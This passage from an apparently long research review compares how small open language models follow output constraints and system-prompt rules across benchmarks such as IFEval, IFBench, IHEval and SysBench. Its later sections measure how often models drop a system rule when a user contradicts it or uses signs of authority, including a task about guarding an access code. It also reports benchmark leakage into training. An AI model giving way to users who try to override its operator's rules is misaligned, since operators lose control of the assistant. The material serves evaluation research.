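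How easily a base model could already predict a dataset's text was a better guide to success than the length of the examples or their similarity in topic to the test. If this finding extends to following constraints, the best instruction data for a model would depend partly on its pretraining, and there would be no general answer to whether pretraining or instruction data determines how well a model follows them.

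Harada and colleagues also mapped 757 of their fine-tuned models by how probable each model found the same set of test questions. The models clustered almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training data, so the team concludes that the base matters more than the SFT data. That is reasonable for the probabilities they measured, but a model can learn to stop at 50 words without much change in the probabilities it assigns to exam questions. Most of the runs also used only 1,000 examples, compared with over two million prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT, and the base will naturally matter more when there is so little training data.

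More training on a narrow task can instead shrink the differences between base models. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes training three 7-billion-parameter code models from different families on the same 100,000 examples of filling gaps in programs. A test of code that models tend to invent scored their answers from 0 to 1 for similarity to the correct code. Scores ranged from about 0.41 to 0.66 before training and from 0.80 to 0.85 afterwards. Models may converge more easily on gap-filling because it has one correct answer, unlike most requests with constraints.

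*How code helps different tasks* (2026) reports a grid closer to Harada and colleagues', with six models, ten kinds of code data and three runs of each combination. All 60 combinations improved the average score on question answering, but only 24 improved the combined average for code and mathematics. A balanced mix of the code data raised the question-answering score by 2.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. After that training, the best and worst of the six models were still almost ten points apart. Here the starting model mattered more than the choice of data, though every dataset was code and none of the scores measured compliance.

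### When the dataset explains most of the variance

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Harada and colleagues. They fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama base models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets from business customers, using 5,000 examples per run. The dataset explained 56 to 87% of the variance in final loss on held-out replies. Qwen and Llama models of similar size reached similar losses, so they found no separate effect of model family.

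A dataset can account for most of the variance in loss without making any model better or worse at following instructions. Each dataset's loss was measured on its own replies, and some text is harder to predict than other text. The number of tokens per example also differed by a factor of about 20 between datasets and explained much of the variation in loss.

The team also found that a lower loss usually went with better replies within a fixed model, dataset and recipe, but not reliably between model families. Two models with the same loss could differ in reply quality, so the absence of a family effect on loss is only weak evidence about compliance.

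### An experiment that could divide the credit

To measure how much the base and the recipe each contribute, a researcher would need to apply every recipe to every base, repeat the training, and score the results on compliance. Each model's score could then be written as

score = overall average + base effect + recipe effect + interaction + run-to-run variation.

The interaction is the part that depends on the particular pairing of base model and recipe, as when a dataset raises Qwen's score by ten points and Llama's by two. Each term's share of the differences is its variance divided by the total variance.

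A modest version could use five bases of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Apertus, Marin, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. It could train each base on each of two SFT datasets, with and without subsequent reinforcement learning on constraints. These four recipes would separate the effect of instruction data from that of reinforcement learning. Three runs of each combination of base and recipe would produce 60 models to test.

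The compute required would be manageable. Pyatkin and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs each took about a day on eight processors, so thirty runs would take about 240 processor-days, plus the compute for SFT. By comparison, Ai2 used over 57,000 processor-days to train its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

Even so, a learning rate that suits one base model might hold another back, and the resulting gap would look like a difference in pretraining. O'Neill and colleagues found that a rule for choosing learning rates fitted on Qwen3 worked almost as well on Llama, and that one fitted on Llama worked almost as well on Qwen3. A common rule may therefore be fair for SFT, but they didn't test reinforcement learning. Every model should also have the same chat template, output limit and policy on reasoning, unlike in Pyatkin and colleagues' runs.

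The tests should include reliable@10 as well as IFEval and IFBench. With several training runs per combination, the researcher should calculate reliability for each trained model before averaging, as Choi does for instruction sensitivity. If one model fails on one wording and another model fails on a different wording, averaging their scores first could make both look stable.

It is harder to control for differences in how much instruction data the base models saw during pretraining. Ai2 notes that the size and composition of Llama 3.1's pretraining corpus are unknown, as are those of Qwen3's, so a large effect from changing the base model could partly reflect undisclosed instruction data in those corpora.

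One way to test for this is to give all the models the same practice on a task before scoring them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that such practice, done through reinforcement learning, made model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree more closely. If Qwen3's lead on constraints disappeared after all five bases had a little practice, unequal familiarity would be a likely explanation. The near-equal IFBench scores in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment might have a similar cause. Qwen3's original lead would still matter to the online shop, which has to use a model as its developer released it.

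Five bases would also give only a rough estimate of how much bases differ in general. In Pyatkin and colleagues' grid, leaving out OLMo 2 removes almost all of the family effect on IFEval. A larger study could add several checkpoints of one fully open base, each trained on a known amount of instruction data, and test whether the base effect grows with that amount.

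## Whether trained compliance carries over to new constraints and wordings

A model that scores 85 on IFEval may have learned to follow output constraints in general, or it may have learned only the benchmark's 25 constraint types. The score doesn't show which, but tests that change the constraint, its numbers, the form of the conversation or the wording should. If high scores mostly reflect training on those types, small open models differ largely in which constraints their developers chose to train on, and the online shop can't assume that a high-scoring model will follow the shop's own rules.

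### The evidence for overfitting to IFEval

A model overfits when it does well on cases it practiced but much worse on new cases of the same skill. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that most models have overfitted to IFEval. They note that models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80 on it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50 on IFBench. They attribute the gap to IFBench's unfamiliar constraints, since the two benchmarks have much the same tasks and scoring.

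But the team also deliberately picked challenging constraints. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model that has seen neither benchmark. The gap could therefore reflect difficulty as well as overfitting. To find out how much of it comes from practice, researchers could train one model only on IFBench's constraint types and another only on IFEval's, then test both models on both benchmarks.

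*STAIF* reports that Ai2's Tülu 3 8B leads Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 78.2 to 64.8 on IFEval, but only by 23.1 to 22.8 on IFBench. The much smaller lead on IFBench suggests that Tülu overfit to IFEval, but the paper's IFEval score for Llama may be too low. *STAIF* gives Llama 69.3 under IFEval's loose scoring rule, while Ai2 measured 80.6 under the same rule and found the two models less than two points apart.

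Pyatkin and colleagues compare Tülu 3 8B's results on each type of constraint before and after reinforcement learning on constraints. The training included IFEval's constraint types and 29 others that the team wrote, but none of IFBench's.

| Benchmark | Type of constraint | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval | Format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| IFEval | Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
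| IFEval | Length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench | Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench | Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench | Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench | Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The training also helped with constraints it did not include. The 41-point gain on word constraints is far too large to be chance, but the 8-point gain on counting could be, because each of IFBench's seven groups has only a fraction of its 300 prompts.

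The IFBench team split one taxonomy of constraints into training and test sets, and designed the training constraints to cover skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting. IFBench therefore tests whether a model can follow constraints related to those it was trained on. A shop's rule against naming a competitor's product may be less closely related to the training constraints.

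### More constraints per prompt, and more kinds of constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues varied features of the training data one at a time to find out which ones help a model follow new constraints. They mostly started from the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B.

They first varied the number of constraints, attaching between one and n to each request, with n ranging from 1 to 6. Training with up to five or six constraints worked better on both benchmarks than training with up to three. This is surprising, because IFEval's prompts have no more than three constraints and IFBench's no more than two. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 256 of IFBench's 300 prompts have just one constraint.

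Training on prompts that combine constraints may teach a model to treat each constraint as a separate requirement instead of recognising a familiar type of prompt. A simpler explanation is that a prompt with six constraints gives the model more practice than a prompt with one. Comparing training sets with the same total number of constraints, spread over more or fewer prompts, would separate the two effects.

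In another experiment, the team trained on its own 29 constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many were included. So practice on IFEval's types mainly raises the IFEval score, as expected from the overfitting argument. This is also a reason to distrust comparisons of two small models on IFEval alone, since a developer can raise that score without improving much on anything else.

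The experiment has no training run that uses only IFEval's constraint types, and none that excludes them all. The first kind would show how a model does on IFBench after the narrow training that the team suspects other developers of doing.

### Unfamiliar numbers and missing categories

Most constraints contain a number or a word that the developer can change. Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a constraint with some numbers can follow it with others. For example, one version of the training used "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, while the test used N between 1 and 20. Other versions of the training used the same range as the test, or a wider range that included it.

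Training on a range separate from the test's gave consistently lower IFEval scores than the other versions. Training on the wider range did as well as training on the test's own range, and often better. The model had apparently learned something about particular numbers along with the rule, and training on more varied numbers made it less dependent on them.

The example suggests that a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences may also have done worse because the training was too easy. Most replies have fewer than 20 sentences, so they rarely exceed such a limit, and a model learns nothing from a group of replies that all pass. For "at least N sentences", the higher range would be harder, so separate scores for maximums and minimums would help test this explanation.

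The team also left one IFEval category out of training at a time. IFEval scores fell most when the missing category was length constraints or keywords. Leaving out letter case or format barely changed the score, and the model still reached 89.65.

Skill with letter case and format may seem to transfer from other constraints better than skill with length and keywords because the model started out better at them. Before any of this training, it already passed 94% of the format constraints and 83% of those on letter case, compared with 69% of the length constraints, so it had little to learn about format and much to learn about length. The experiment does show that practice on everything else was a poor substitute for practice on length, which is a problem for a shop with a 50-word limit and a model whose developer neglected such limits.

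### From a single message to a conversation

Pyatkin and colleagues built a test in which the user sets a task, the assistant replies, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. For example, a customer might get a long answer about returning shoes and then ask the assistant to cut it to 50 words. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single messages, on such conversations, or on a mixture of both.

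| Training | IFEval types, single message | IFBench types, single message | IFEval types, conversation | IFBench types, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Conversations | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mixture | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

Training on single messages carried over well to conversations, but training on conversations raised the model's single-message IFBench score only from 31.3 to 34.7. In those conversations, the constraint came in a separate message asking for a rewrite, so the model may never have learned to pick it out of a longer prompt.

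The team's table doesn't support its claim that training on conversations mostly improved IFBench scores in conversation. The model in the table scored slightly lower after training on conversations than after training on single messages, and a model trained from the Qwen2.5 base scored 50.0 either way. The mixture gave the best IFBench scores in both settings, which fits the other evidence that variety in training helps with unfamiliar constraints.

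Earlier post-training seems to help this kind of transfer. After training on single messages, the model trained from the base scored 79.9 on IFEval's constraint types in single messages and 57.4 in conversations, a drop of 22.5 points. The Instruct version's score dropped by four points.

### New wordings of familiar requests

All of these tests word each request in only one way, but the WISE experiments with equivalent phrasings showed that wording alone can change compliance a great deal. Dong and colleagues reduced this inconsistency in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on variants of IFEval's prompts, which raised its reliable@10 above 45. Fine-tuning on Alpaca instead lowered the score slightly.

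The training variants and the test prompts come from the same 541 original prompts, so a model could be trained on a request for a blog post of at least 420 words about sleep and then tested on the same request with a minimum of 400.

Because of that overlap, the result is not evidence of a general gain. Dong and colleagues describe the two datasets as extremes of relatedness, and the informative tests lie in between. One would use IFEval's constraints attached to unrelated tasks. Another would train on variants of half the original prompts and test on variants of the other half. Until someone runs these tests, the result shows only that a developer can make a model steadier on requests close to its training examples. Even on those requests, the model trained on near copies still failed at least one prompt in more than half of the groups.

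A separate experiment by the same team counts against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation. If models follow an instruction because they have seen similar text before, they should do better on prompts that they find easy to predict. The researchers took 600 prompts that a model had followed and 600 that it hadn't, and tested whether various signals distinguished the two groups. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a followed prompt above a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

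| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence that it will succeed | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| How predictable the prompt is to the model | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| A classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.757 | 0.759 |

Predictable wording did not help. This doesn't rule out overfitting to IFEval's constraint types, because a model could have practiced a type of constraint without finding the whole prompt predictable. The classifier used the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and was right about three times in four. Some failures are evidently under way before the reply begins, though asking the model doesn't reveal them.

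### An ability that models use only some of the time

Dong and colleagues also sampled several replies to each prompt and counted a group of ten prompts as passed if every prompt had at least one passing reply. On a single attempt, Qwen3-4B scored 52.1 and Qwen3-8B scored 58.8. With three replies per prompt, both overtook the single-attempt score of 71.0 from Llama 3.3 70B, the most reliable open model in the main test. The gains levelled off at around 12 replies.

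So a small model that fails on one wording can often succeed with the same wording on another attempt, and much of its unreliability is inconsistency. This suggests that pretraining is not the main obstacle for these models on IFEval's constraint types, but the same may not be true of harder constraints.

The comparison makes the small models look better than they are, because it assumes that something can pick out the passing reply. A short program can do this for a word limit, so the shop could have its assistant draft three answers and send the first one under 50 words. Nobody has such a program for "be polite about competitors", and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be hard to extend to tasks without a good way of selecting replies.

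Giving a model more time to reason is a less dependable remedy. In tests, it usually improved reliability, most of all for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

### Instructions that contradict a habit

The constraints in IFEval and IFBench add requirements to a good answer, while *Inverse IFEval* tests whether a model can follow instructions to do what its training examples taught it not to do. Its instructions reverse conventions that annotators follow in common SFT datasets, such as correct answers and tidy formatting. It has 1,012 questions in eight categories, half in English and half in Chinese. One prompt has ten easy questions and tells the model to get exactly five right. Another asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without lists or paragraph breaks. Other language models judge the replies and agree with human experts about 98% of the time.

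The team also tested Qwen3-8B, but it broke down the scores by category only for larger models. The smallest of these is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. These are its English results, with and without reasoning:

| What the prompt requires | Instruct version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 76.42 | 75.61 |
| Answers based only on a text that contains false claims | 45.68 | 72.22 |
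| Obeying an instruction that changes partway through | 39.51 | 60.49 |
| Noticing that a familiar puzzle asks something else | 38.10 | 47.62 |
| Noticing that a question is flawed | 27.04 | 11.11 |
| Unusual formatting | 15.99 | 31.31 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 14.34 | 57.35 |
| Deliberate errors in the text | 13.95 | 47.29 |
| Overall | 30.43 | 49.21 |

The model complies with requests to leave out code comments three times in four, even though they go against habit as much as the other requests do. Breaking a convention is apparently not hard in itself. Some of the other categories demand more, such as writing one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third, which also requires counting.

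The flawed-question category is a doubtful test of compliance. It includes multiple-choice questions with no correct option and no instruction to object, so a model that picks the closest option is arguably following instructions. Without that category, the reasoning version's advantage would be larger.

Rankings on IFEval don't carry over well. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct came fifth among the compared models on IFEval and 13th or lower on Inverse IFEval. The researchers blame habits from SFT, which is plausible, but they don't compare any model before and after SFT. A base model has also read far more correct answers than deliberately wrong ones, so the habit may predate SFT. It doesn't seem to be permanent. When the researchers sampled 32 replies per question from five large models and kept the best, four of the five scored close to or above 90.

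### Small models told to answer wrongly

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a simpler test on Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model ordinary questions with either a normal instruction or a reversed one. The reversed instruction asked for an incorrect option, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a sum. Their measure leaves out questions that a model can't answer anyway:

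failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions / questions answered correctly under the normal one.

A model that always obeys scores 0. One that picks at random scores about 25% on questions with four options and 50% on sentiment, so a much higher rate means the model is sticking to the right answer. The table gives averages over three wordings of the instruction. RACE-Middle tests reading comprehension, and Rotten Tomatoes consists of film reviews.

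| Parameters (billions) | RACE-Middle, normal accuracy | RACE-Middle, failure rate | ARC-Challenge, failure rate | Rotten Tomatoes, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70.15 | 95.72 | 79.75 | 93.57 |
| 2 | 81.11 | 97.97 | 92.06 | 84.14 |
| 4 | 90.62 | 80.74 | 36.06 | 36.83 |
| 9 | 92.76 | 25.09 | 20.06 | 49.92 |
| 27 | 95.01 | 4.15 | 0.53 | 8.63 |

The two smallest models almost always gave the correct answer when told not to. The 4-billion-parameter model has published IFEval scores of 87 to 90, but it ignored the instruction on four out of five reading questions that it could answer. Size matters more here than in most comparisons between families. According to Farajidizaji and Raina, these models share an architecture and a post-training recipe, so the differences between them are unlikely to come from developers choosing different data.

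In the middle of the range, compliance depended heavily on wording. On 197 sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57.29% across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.46 points. Because failure rates must lie between 0 and 100%, these figures are possible only if the model followed one wording almost every time and failed to follow the other two in most cases. An evaluator who used only the wording it followed would call the model compliant.

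The setup may exaggerate the problem. Farajidizaji and Raina switched reasoning off, and for the multiple-choice and sentiment questions they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers at the first token. The model therefore had to find the correct answer and reverse it without writing out any steps. Since reasoning raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score for deliberately wrong answers from 14 to 57, small models might also do better if they could write out their reasoning. On the sums, which allowed a written reply, the 0.8-billion-parameter model's failure rate was about 60%, lower than on most of the other tests.

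### Whether IFBench still tests unfamiliar constraints

IFBench can distinguish general instruction-following ability from practice on the tested constraints only while developers keep its 58 constraint types out of training. Its checking programs are public, so anyone could use them as training rewards.

Several recipes from 2026 document their training data well enough to check for overlap with IFBench's constraint types, and they either exclude those types or build their own constraints. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses Ai2's public training set of 95,373 prompts, which leaves out IFBench's types. It also tests on 2,000 prompts held back from that set, so its scores measure how well models follow familiar constraints in new requests. *Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a run aimed at IFBench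 in which an automated planner chose datasets that didn't overlap with the benchmark's 58 types. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, starts from its own handwritten constraints and has a larger model combine them, two to six per prompt.

Developers who keep their data secret may be less careful. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that leakage of test questions into training has worsened sharply and now reaches base models. In one example, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a multiple-choice question and then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. That evidence concerns tests with an answer key, which IFBench lacks. Practice on IFBench's 58 constraint types would be harder to detect, because the model would score well without reciting anything.

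Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes IFBench in its overall index. In a May 2026 interview, the company's Declan Jackson said that most tests in the index stop distinguishing between models within about six months, but that IFBench hadn't (Ai2, 2026). He gave two reasons: few laboratories train heavily for instruction following, which seldom improves as a by-product of work on coding or tool use, and the constraints are too varied for a narrow training recipe to cover. The top score at the time was 82.9%, from xAI's Grok 4.20.

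Ai2 has an interest in its own benchmark, IFBench, but the scores support the claim that it still separates models. They cluster by developer and don't follow general capability. Claude Opus 4.7, which was near the top of the overall index, and two smaller Claude models all scored between 54% and 59%. Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think had scored 68.1 in Ai2's own tests after a long run of reinforcement learning on constraints. Targeted training can evidently put an open model ahead of a far more capable one on this benchmark. Olmo's training data are public and exclude IFBench's constraint types. For most of the other high scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model carried its training over to new constraints or had already practised the types being tested.

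Newer tests rely less on constraints that a program can check. *LIFT* (2026) reports that two of them, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, have experts write the criteria for each prompt. It reports that training on such criteria also improved scores on other instruction-following benchmarks that the models hadn't trained for. Neither project has released its training data, so outsiders can't check how much those benchmarks differed from it.

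## Whether following the system prompt is a separate skill

IFEval and most of the tests built on it put every constraint in the user's message, but the online shop's rule is in the system prompt. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed 77.9% of a set of IFEval prompts with the constraints at the start of the user's message, but only 66.6% with the same constraints in the system message, even though nobody contradicted them. This suggests that following the two is not a single skill, so the shop may not be able to choose a model by its IFEval score.

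IFEval scores are a fair guide to which small models follow an uncontested rule, but a poor guide to whether they will keep following it when a user objects.

### System text in different chat templates

Llama 3's chat template marks system text with its own markers. DeepSeek's template for its R1 models puts system text at the front of the conversation with no marker identifying its source. Qwen2.5's template supplies a default system message if the developer doesn't write one. In 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemma 2 didn't support system messages, and Mistral's models didn't distinguish them from user messages.

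These arrangements change between generations, so a model's own template file is a safer guide than the history of its family. In July 2026, McCauley and colleagues reported that Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning switched on, obeyed the system message over a conflicting user message in 93.5 to 100% of cases at the three levels of their test.

A model learns from training examples what the markers around a system prompt mean, so the markers alone don't make it follow the prompt. If nearly every system message in those examples is a version of "You are a helpful assistant", a good reply looks the same whether or not the model uses that text, so training doesn't teach it to follow rules placed there.

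Mu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on two sets of examples of equal size. One had only generic system messages, while the other included many specific ones. Training on the second set instead of the first raised the IFEval score from 50.9 to 59.6 when the constraints were in the system message, but only from 53.4 to 56.0 when they were in the user's message. The test used only a few hundred prompts, so the six-point difference between the two gains could partly be chance, but it is what one would expect if models learn to follow system messages as a separate skill.

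In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for differences in how open models process system and user messages by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it chooses the next one. Relabelling a system message as a user message barely changed its share of the attention. They conclude that the ability to follow system messages depends more on the training data than on the label. That is plausible, but a model could give a message equal attention under either label and still use it differently.

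DeepSeek R1 lacks the marker but still scored 74.7 on the system-message version of IFEval. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a far smaller model, scored 66.2 in the same set of results. After further training on system prompts, the Llama model beat R1 on all five of Mu and colleagues' main benchmarks.

### When the user contradicts the rule

IHEval, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, all scored by programs. The tasks fall into four groups:

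- **Rule following.** The system message sets a format from IFEval, in a single message or over two turns.
- **Task execution.** The system message asks the model to extract verbs, translate into Spanish or identify a language.
- **Safety.** The system message tells the model to guard an access code.
- **Tool use.** The model has to work with a web page or a list of usernames that a tool returns.

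In the conflict setting, for example, the system message may require at least five sections while the user asks for a business proposal with at most three. A reply earns credit only for following the higher-ranking message.

The table shows results for four small open models. "One message" means the rule and the question are both in the user's message. The last three columns are averages over the seven tasks that don't involve tools, because Llama 3 doesn't officially support tools.

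| Model | IFEval rules, one message | IFEval rules, system prompt | IFEval rules, conflict | Seven tasks, one message | Seven tasks, system prompt | Seven tasks, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.7 | 71.1 | 14.5 | 79.4 | 70.3 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 71.4 | 22.7 | 84.4 | 74.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 58.1 | 48.7 | 14.5 | 72.9 | 65.8 | 19.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 22.6 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 19.0 |

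Moving the IFEval rules to the system prompt lowered the scores of three of the models by 6 to 10 points. Mistral's score did not drop, as one would expect if its template treats the system and user roles alike.

The IFEval ranking does not hold in the conflict setting. Llama 3.1 leads Mistral by 27 points when the rule and the question share a message, but trails it by 8 when the user contradicts the rule. A model that is good at following instructions is also good at following the user's conflicting request. Zhang and colleagues classified the errors of six mostly larger models and found that in 87% of rule-following failures, the model obeyed only the conflicting request. Mistral's higher score may therefore come partly from failing to do what the user asked, rather than from giving priority to the system prompt.

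More parameters didn't solve the problem. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3 when the IFEval rules were in one message and 14.3 in the conflict setting, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen2 72B, the best open model of the 13 that Zhang and colleagues tested, averaged 47.8 across all the conflict tasks.

The firmness of each instruction's wording affected scores more than it should have. When the system message asked for a Spanish translation and the user's text asked for the answer to a mathematics problem, models scored 28.3 on average. The average rose to 50.6 when the system message demanded a translation and nothing else, and fell to 10.4 when the user's request was made equally firm instead. Explicitly stating the order of priority hardly helped, raising Llama 3.1 70B's average from 14.0 to 17.1. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a similar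 finding from other researchers, that models respond more to social signs of authority than to the official ranking of roles.

### Where the rankings agree

SysBench reports somewhat different results on conflicts. Qin and colleagues collected 500 system messages from online logs, had annotators refine them, and wrote five user messages for each. Of the 2,500 user messages, 549 contradict the system message, and the model should decline or ignore them. GPT-4o checks each reply against a human-written list of the relevant constraints and agrees with human reviewers over 94% of the time. The table shows the share of replies that met every constraint, including those from GLM-4-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

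| Model | Compatible requests | Contradictory requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48.3 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.3 | 18.6 |

Llama and GLM score the same on compatible requests but 14 points apart on contradictory ones, so models that follow system rules equally well don't necessarily resist equally well when a user tries to break them. But Llama beats Qwen2 by 24 points on contradictory requests, even though the two tied on IHEval's conflicting format rules.

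The kind of conflict may explain this. Many of SysBench's contradictory requests fall outside the assistant's role, and a model may have learned to decline those from ordinary safety training. IHEval's user asks for a harmless change of format, which most training examples would teach the model to make. The shop would want to test both kinds of conflict, since an assistant that refuses to discuss politics may still write 300 words when a user asks for them.

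Within one family, IFEval and conflict scores can line up well. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, tested several models that reason before answering. These are their scores before any further training, with IFEval scored by individual constraint:

| Model | IFEval | IHEval, no conflict | IHEval, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
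| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 56.4 | 49.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.5 | 84.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 88.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.0 | 90.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 |

All three columns rank the models in the same order, but the gaps are very different. Qwen3.6 leads Qwen3-14B by 3.5 points on IFEval and by 30 in conflicts. Phi is 28 points behind Qwen3-4B on IFEval but only 12 behind in conflicts. A buyer who compared only IFEval scores would see little reason to prefer Qwen3.6 for a job where users often challenge the rules.

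Reasoning helps more in conflicts than on IFEval. Qwen3-8B's score in conflicts fell from 34.8 to 25.1 without reasoning, while its IFEval score rose slightly.

### Keeping a rule through a conversation

Because a system prompt applies to every reply, Qin and colleagues also counted the conversations in which a model hadn't yet broken any constraint. The figures below cover the 356 conversations in which later questions build on earlier ones.

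| Model | After turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 66.6% | 38.8% | 22.8% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 34.3% | 18.3% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 52.5% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The figures would fall even if a model never forgot anything, so the drop alone is not evidence of rapid forgetting. If a model met every constraint in 60% of its replies, and each reply was independent of the others, it would get through five turns without a failure only 8% of the time.

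A fairer comparison is between first replies and later ones. Across all 500 conversations, SysBench's published rates imply that Llama met every constraint in about 60% of first replies and 44% of later ones. The implied drop was larger for GLM (63% to 39%) and Qwen2 (48% to 22%). Part of the drop may be due to harder questions, since Qin and colleagues note that the opening question in these linked conversations tends to be simpler.

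A model's own mistakes also make further ones more likely. When Qin and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with correct ones, later replies improved, mainly in the linked conversations. IHEval's two-turn task shows the same effect. Six models, most of them larger, averaged 79.6 on the second reply when the first turn followed the system prompt's format. The average fell to 68.9 when the earlier reply had broken the format, and to 59.5 when the earlier user message had also asked for the wrong format. If the shop's assistant once writes 200 words, its next reply is more likely to run long too. The shop could shorten that reply before sending the conversation back to the model.

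In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured whether a system prompt helps in longer conversations. In their test, the user keeps changing the topic and the constraints, and the conversation ends when the model fails three times in a row. They ran three models on a sample of 50 conversations, with and without a system prompt explaining the task.

| Model | Turns fully correct, with system prompt | Turns fully correct, without |
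|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.3% | 43.3% |
| Llama 4 | 35.7% | 37.5% |

Gemini's conversations also became shorter, averaging 11 turns instead of almost 16. The changes for DeepSeek and Llama could be due to chance in a sample of this size, so they don't establish that system prompts harm Llama 4. All three models are much larger than the ones a shop might run on its own hardware. Still, the experiment shows that the same system prompt can help one model much more than another, and that whether a tester includes it can change the gaps between models.

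### Training on real system prompts

To find out how much training could help small models, Mu and colleagues collected system prompts from two public collections of custom assistants, OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. They removed unsuitable prompts and set 14 aside for testing, which left 1,850. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract each prompt's rules and write about five user messages that were compatible with them and about five that might lead a model to break them. They then used GPT-4o, with access to web search and other tools, to answer the resulting 18,497 messages.

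These examples made up about an eighth of a supervised fine-tuning mixture. The rest included detailed personas, tool use, precise instructions and real conversations. For comparison, the team also trained on an equal number of examples with generic system messages.

For DPO, 9,968 pairs used a GPT-4o reply as the preferred one and a reply from Mistral 7B, which often ignored the system message, as the rejected one. Claude chose the worst of three Mistral replies for each pair. In another 10,000 pairs, the preferred reply followed the system prompt, and the rejected one answered the same question but was written for a different system prompt. A further 10,000 pairs dealt with precise instructions.

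The team applied the same training to four base models. In the table, "system IFEval" is IFEval with its constraints in the system message, and "real prompts" is a set of 239 handwritten tests based on the 14 reserved system prompts, judged by GPT-4o.

| Base model | System IFEval: generic SFT | Richer SFT | Richer SFT and DPO | Real prompts: generic SFT | Richer SFT | Richer SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
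| Llama 3 8B | 52.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 46.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.9 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 35.1 | 44.5 | 64.9 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.1 | 39.8 | 69.1 | 22.2 | 35.6 | 56.5 |

DPO contributed more than the better SFT data in every row. For OLMo 2 7B on system IFEval, the SFT data added 9 points and DPO added another 20. DPO played a larger role here than in Olmo 3's scores, probably because the preference pairs were built to contrast following a system prompt with ignoring it. The base model mattered too. After identical training, Llama 3 8B scored 13 points higher than OLMo 2 7B on system IFEval, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama did about as well as Qwen2.5 7B.

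The method also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Its score rose from 66.2 to 83.8 on system IFEval and from 47.3 to 66.9 on the real prompts, beating OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on both. Its MMLU score fell by two points.

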